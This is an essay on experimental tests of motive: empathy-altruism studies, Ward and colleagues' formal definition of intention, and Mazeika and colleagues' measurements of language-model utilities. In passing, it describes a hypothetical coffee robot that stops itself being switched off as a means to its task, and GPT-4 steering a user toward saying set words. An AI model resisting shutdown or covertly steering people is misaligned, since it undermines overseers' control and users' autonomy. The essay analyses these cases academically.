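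Guilt is harder to remove, because people can feel it even when no one is watching. One study gave some participants an excuse not to help by showing them that only two of the seven people asked before them had agreed. It showed the others that five of the seven had agreed. Another study had participants choose between two tasks. Each correct answer earned them a raffle ticket for a $30 prize in one task and spared someone an electric shock in the other. Some participants learned that one task used numbers and the other used letters, and that most people preferred whichever kind went with the raffle. They could then choose the raffle and tell themselves that they just preferred that kind of task.

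In one study, people could volunteer to take another student's shocks, but only if they passed a qualifying test. The experimenters told some of them that most people failed it. Someone who wanted only to avoid guilt could then volunteer, make little effort and fail without blaming herself. When they thought the test was hard, people with low empathy did worse on it, while people with high empathy did better, as we would expect if the high-empathy group wanted to pass.

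The evidence about happier motives is less clear. Smith, Keating and Stotland proposed in 1989 that people with empathy help because they look forward to sharing the other person's joy. If so, empathy shouldn't increase helping when the helper will never learn the outcome. Empathy did increase helping in that case in the original comparison, but the experiment failed a check on whether it had worked as planned. When the researchers regrouped the participants by how much more empathy than distress they reported, the result favoured the shared-joy explanation.

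Batson's team responded by letting people choose whether to hear a second interview with someone in need. They told participants that the person's chance of improving substantially was 20, 50 or 80 per cent. People who wanted to share in the person's joy should have been keener to listen when good news was more likely, but those with high empathy weren't. This shows that they didn't want the second interview for the joy, but it doesn't directly show why they would have helped.

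Robert Cialdini and his colleagues argued that empathy makes people sad and that they help others in order to feel better themselves. Mark Schaller and Cialdini reported some support for this in 1988 but admitted that the support was weak. Two studies by Batson's team then found that people with high empathy helped even when they expected their mood to improve anyway. Batson and Shaw think the sadness explanation is probably wrong but allow that they may be mistaken.

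Experiments that remove one reward at a time can also fail to detect that someone helps for more than one reward. Suppose relief and pride each add 5 to someone's utility, and helping itself subtracts 4. If she can get only one of these rewards without helping, she still helps to get the other. She looks like an altruist whichever reward is removed, but she would stop helping if she could get both without helping.

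### Whether an egoist can always name another reward

Sober and Wilson accept that such experiments refute simple forms of egoism, but as Brunero explains, they don't think this shows that more complex forms must fail too. Testing whether someone helps for money or reputation is easy, because people sometimes visibly give these up. Internal rewards, such as a good feeling or a clear conscience, are much harder to separate from helping. If people helped Elaine when they could have escaped their distress by leaving, an egoist can reply that they wanted to avoid feeling guilty later.

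Sober and Wilson imagine a heroin addict who can get the drug only by helping people. He isn't an altruist, and they think the same is true of someone hooked on the pleasure of helping. They therefore don't accept that we can end the argument by calling anyone who helps for a good feeling an altruist.

In a reply, *Unto Others: A Service... and a Disservice* (2000), Batson objects that experiments have already ruled out the egoistic explanations Sober and Wilson offer. He has a good case about guilt, which three of his studies targeted. But Sober and Wilson's more general point is that an egoist can always suggest another unlisted goal.

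The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a selfish motive that sealed envelopes can't rule out. Many people believe that God knows what they do and may punish them. If they also believe that God is more likely to punish them for ignoring someone they feel for, they have a selfish reason to help even when no other human will know. Researchers could test this, for instance by comparing believers with people who have no such beliefs, but according to the entry, nobody has explored it systematically.

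Even if every egoistic explanation failed, people might still help because they ultimately want to obey a moral principle or a social norm, or out of habit, with no ultimate desire behind it. In an altruism experiment, a person who wants to do what is right behaves much like a person who wants Elaine to be well. To tell them apart, we would need a case where following the principle and helping Elaine require different actions, such as a chance to help her by treating someone else unfairly.

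A further objection is that people who feel close to someone stop distinguishing her from themselves, so when they help her they are really helping themselves. Cialdini and colleagues measured this by asking people to choose a pair of overlapping circles to represent the relationship and to rate how far they would use the word "we". They found that these ratings predicted helping but empathy did not. Batson's team found problems with their methods, and when it corrected them, empathy again predicted helping.

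The objection also confuses being like someone with being the same person. If Sophia saves at 30 for her old age, she is being prudent, because the old woman will be Sophia. A student who feels that she and Elaine are alike doesn't believe that she is Elaine. Overlapping circles may measure how similar or close two people feel, but they give us no reason to think that either is confused about who is getting the shocks.

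Sober and Wilson think evolution provides better evidence than experiments. They compare a parent who ultimately wants her children to do well with one who looks after them only for the pleasure of it. The second parent will neglect her children whenever something else is more pleasant, so natural selection should favour the direct desire, which is more reliable. Brunero imagines a third parent, who does exactly what the first does but only because of internal rewards. Natural selection acts on behaviour, so it can't favour the first over the third. If Sober and Wilson reply that the two would behave differently, psychologists could look for the difference in an experiment. According to *Sober & Wilson’s evolutionary arguments for psychological altruism*, the philosopher Stephen Stich finds three of their four evolutionary arguments unconvincing on their own terms and thinks the fourth leaves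 out recent work in cognitive science.

The experiments have still made helping harder for an egoist to explain. Before them, she could explain all helping with one or two familiar motives. Now she needs a motive that leads people to help even when they can easily escape, when nobody would know if they didn't help, when they have a good excuse not to, or when their mood has improved. It must also affect people with empathy more than others. Other motives may meet these conditions, but a desire for the other person's welfare is the most straightforward one that does.

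### Guaranteeing an outcome

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, formally define intention using the idea behind these experiments. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make the other action just as good for the agent.

Suppose a man burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy a neighbour's car. If the insurer were going to pay him anyway, he would no longer want to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. If the car were going to burn anyway, he would still start the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

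For both Ruth and Nadia, exercise raises the chance of health from 0.6 to 0.8. Exercising is worth 80 to Ruth. If we guarantee that she will be just as healthy without it, staying at home is also worth 80, so her health is a sufficient reason for her to exercise.

For Nadia, we treat the exercise and her health as separate effects of her decision, and add them one at a time to the option of staying at home.

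| What we guarantee if Nadia stays at home | Value of staying at home | Value of exercising |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45 | 85 |
| The health she would have had | 60 | 85 |
| The exercise, without its health benefit | 70 | 85 |
| Both | 85 | 85 |

Neither guarantee is enough by itself. Ward and colleagues therefore count a set of outcomes as intended if guaranteeing the whole set would be enough and guaranteeing any smaller part would not. Under this rule, Nadia intends both outcomes. The rule also covers the helper who wants both relief and pride, because we guarantee the two rewards together. It excludes side effects. Someone who gives to charity to help people, impress her friends and pay less tax doesn't intend to receive the charity's newsletter, because the guaranteed set is still enough without it.

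In general, health is a sufficient reason to exercise if exercise's own share of its value is zero or less:

p(a − b) + (1 − p)(c − d) ≤ 0

The test is weaker than the weak dominance principle in one respect, because it averages the two rows instead of checking each. The man who likes exercise when he is healthy and hates it when he is ill has an own share of zero if exercise raises his chance of health to 0.6. Ward and colleagues' definition then implies that he exercises only to be healthy. The weak dominance principle at least shows that he isn't indifferent to exercise.

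The definition deliberately counts means as intended, as well as goals. A robot that fetches coffee has to get beans, work the espresso machine and prevent itself from being switched off first. It intends each of these steps, because it could leave a step out of its plan if that step were going to happen anyway. To tell whether an intended outcome is a goal or a means, we have to separate the outcomes from each other as well as from the action. If the robot lost all interest in beans once it could deliver coffee without them, beans would be only a means.

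Ward and colleagues also give a version of the test that doesn't require us to know the agent's utilities. We fix an outcome and see whether the agent changes its behaviour. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent always does what is best for it, however we alter its environment, and departs from its usual behaviour only when it gains from the change.

They apply this to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. An AI agent learned to collect it reliably, but nobody could tell from its success whether it was pursuing the coin or the right-hand end. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent kept going to the right-hand end, so getting the coin wasn't a sufficient reason for what it did. Agents that had trained with coins in many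 different places changed course to collect them.

For language models, Ward and colleagues provide a few demonstrations with OpenAI's GPT-4 rather than a controlled experiment. They told it to get a user to say "banana". It dropped hints about a long yellow fruit, and stopped when the user mentioned a banana unprompted, but kept hinting when the user mentioned an apple. They then told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It tried to get the user to say "monkey" first, and moved on to "banana" once it had succeeded, as we would expect if getting the user to say "monkey" were a means.

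Another demonstration shows how the method can mislead. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the instructions in order to teach him, since it stopped once he had the knowledge. But by naming the explosive, the user may have made GPT-4 notice what the instructions were for, or give more weight to avoiding harm. The experimenters meant to change one outcome but probably also changed the agent's beliefs or priorities. Similarly, a student who hears that most others refused to help may conclude that the victim doesn't need much help, so the experimenters in that study chose a need that didn't depend on how others had responded.

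### Paying for the right to decide

An experimenter can also hold the results fixed and measure how much someone will pay for the means, instead of offering the goal by another route. The economists Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz did this in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014) to find out whether people value being in charge for itself, as well as for letting them choose what suits them.

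In one experiment, a participant had the right to make decisions about a project she shared with a partner. She could keep this right or hand it over to him, but he might then choose a version of the project that suited him better. Whoever was in charge also chose how much effort to put in, and more effort cost more but made success more likely. She had to name the lowest level of effort her partner must put in for her to let him decide. At that level, she should be roughly indifferent between keeping control and giving it up.

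Each of these options gave her known chances of winning various amounts of money. Later, the experimenters offered her the same chances as plain lotteries, with no decision attached, and measured how much money she would accept in place of each. Suppose she values the lottery from keeping control at £10 and the lottery from handing it over at £12. She treated the two as equal when control was at stake, so she was willing to give up £2 to stay in charge.

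A large majority of participants valued the right to decide beyond the money it brought them. This method has an advantage over the escape experiments because it measures how much the means is worth to each person, rather than relying on one yes-or-no choice. The main difficulty is identifying what a participant is paying for. A person who keeps control also avoids depending on someone else, and may enjoy the responsibility or dislike her partner getting his way. The £2 covers all of this. We could let a computer choose in the partner's place to find out whether she wants to decide or just doesn't want another person to decide for her.

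The same question arises for freedom of choice. Suzumura and Xu's extreme consequentialist values a menu exactly as much as its best dish, while their extreme non-consequentialist cares only about how much choice the menu gives her. Pattanaik and Xu proved in 1990 that any ranking of sets by freedom of choice must simply count the options if it meets three plausible conditions: all sets with one option offer equally little freedom, two options offer more freedom than one of them alone, and adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change how they compare. But counting ranks a menu of steak and fish no higher than a menu of steak and gravel, so few people would accept it as a full account of what they want from a menu.

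A diner who cares only about her dinner may pay for a longer menu if she books a week ahead and isn't sure what she will feel like eating.

| | Chance | Steak | Fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the mood for steak | 0.8 | 10 | 6 |
| In the mood for fish | 0.2 | 4 | 9 |

A steak-only menu is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8 to her, and a menu with both is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 9 = 9.8, so she will pay up to 1 to have fish on the menu, purely as a means to a good dinner. To find out whether she also values the choice itself, we have to ask her once she has sat down and knows she wants steak. If she would still pay to have fish on the menu, she isn't paying for a better dinner. She may value having a choice, or she may want something else we haven't listed, such as being seen as someone who eats at restaurants with long menus.

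### Changing what a state leads to

A third method is to look at how the value of a means depends on the chance that it leads to the goal. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Utility Engineering* to test whether large language models value some states of affairs because of what they lead to.

The researchers first had to estimate each model's utilities. They showed the model pairs of short descriptions, such as receiving a pet parrot, and asked which state of the world it would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders, so that a model that always picked the first option would count as indifferent. They then fitted utilities to the answers with a statistical model that represents each outcome's utility as a bell curve. The chance of preferring one outcome to another depends on how far apart the two curves are and how wide they are. The main study covered 23 models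 and 500 outcomes.

The test of means used 20 small scenarios, each with two possible starting states, two possible final states, and a probability of getting from each start to each end. In one scenario, the good ending follows the first start 70 per cent of the time and the second start only 20 per cent. If a model values the starting states only for what they lead to, the utility of each should be the average of the endings' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. If the good ending is worth 10 and the bad one 0, the first start should be worth 7 and the second 2.

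| | First start | Second start | Good ending | Bad ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts valued only as means | 7 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| First start also valued for itself | 9 | 2 | 10 | 0 |

In reinforcement learning terms, the numbers in the first row form a value function with rewards only at the endings. For each scenario, Mazeika and colleagues looked for the pair of rewards whose value function came closest to the model's four utilities, and called the remaining gap the instrumentality loss. Two adjustable rewards have to fit four utilities, so a small loss isn't guaranteed. For example, no pair of rewards fits the second row exactly.

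The loss fell substantially as models became larger and more capable, but it stayed high when the researchers replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones. So the larger models' utilities matched how likely the starting states were to lead to good endings, and the good fit wasn't just a result of having two rewards to adjust.

The same study tested events with uncertain outcomes, such as a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election, without specifying which Democrat. Larger models valued such an event at close to the average of their utilities for the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each was. This result, too, suggests that they consider what an event may lead to when they compare it with others.

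However, the trend with size may simply reflect more consistent answers. Small models answer less consistently, and random errors in the four utilities increase the loss even if a model values the starts only as means. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes had circular preferences. As the errors shrink, the fit should improve, whether or not larger models think more about consequences. The results with unrealistic probabilities don't rule this out, because consistent answers would fit only the probabilities that match them.

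A good fit also doesn't show why a model prefers the first start. A model might value it for its own sake, perhaps because people usually write about it with approval, and give it a utility of 7 for that reason alone. It might give the second start a 2 in the same way. These utilities would fit the value function perfectly, even though the model ignored what follows each start. If the probabilities were reversed, to 20 per cent for the first start and 70 for the second, the predicted utilities would be 2 and 7, and the fit would be poor. So this model would produce both the good fit and the failed control. This possibility is hard to dismiss because things that lead to good results often sound good too.

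The test also does not identify the models' goals, because the researchers chose which states came last and the value function puts all the reward there. If a scenario runs from studying to a good job, for example, the utilities may fit perfectly even if the model values the job only for the income. Extending the scenario by one step would make the job another intermediate state.

We could learn more by telling the model that, in this case, the first start leads to the good ending only 20 per cent of the time. If the model values the start purely as a means and accepts what we tell it, the start's utility should drop from 7 to 2, but if it likes the start for itself, the utility should stay near 7. We could also ask it to compare two complete histories that both end well, one with each start, and then two that both end badly. The weak dominance principle requires both comparisons, and utilities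 for the four separate states don't provide them.
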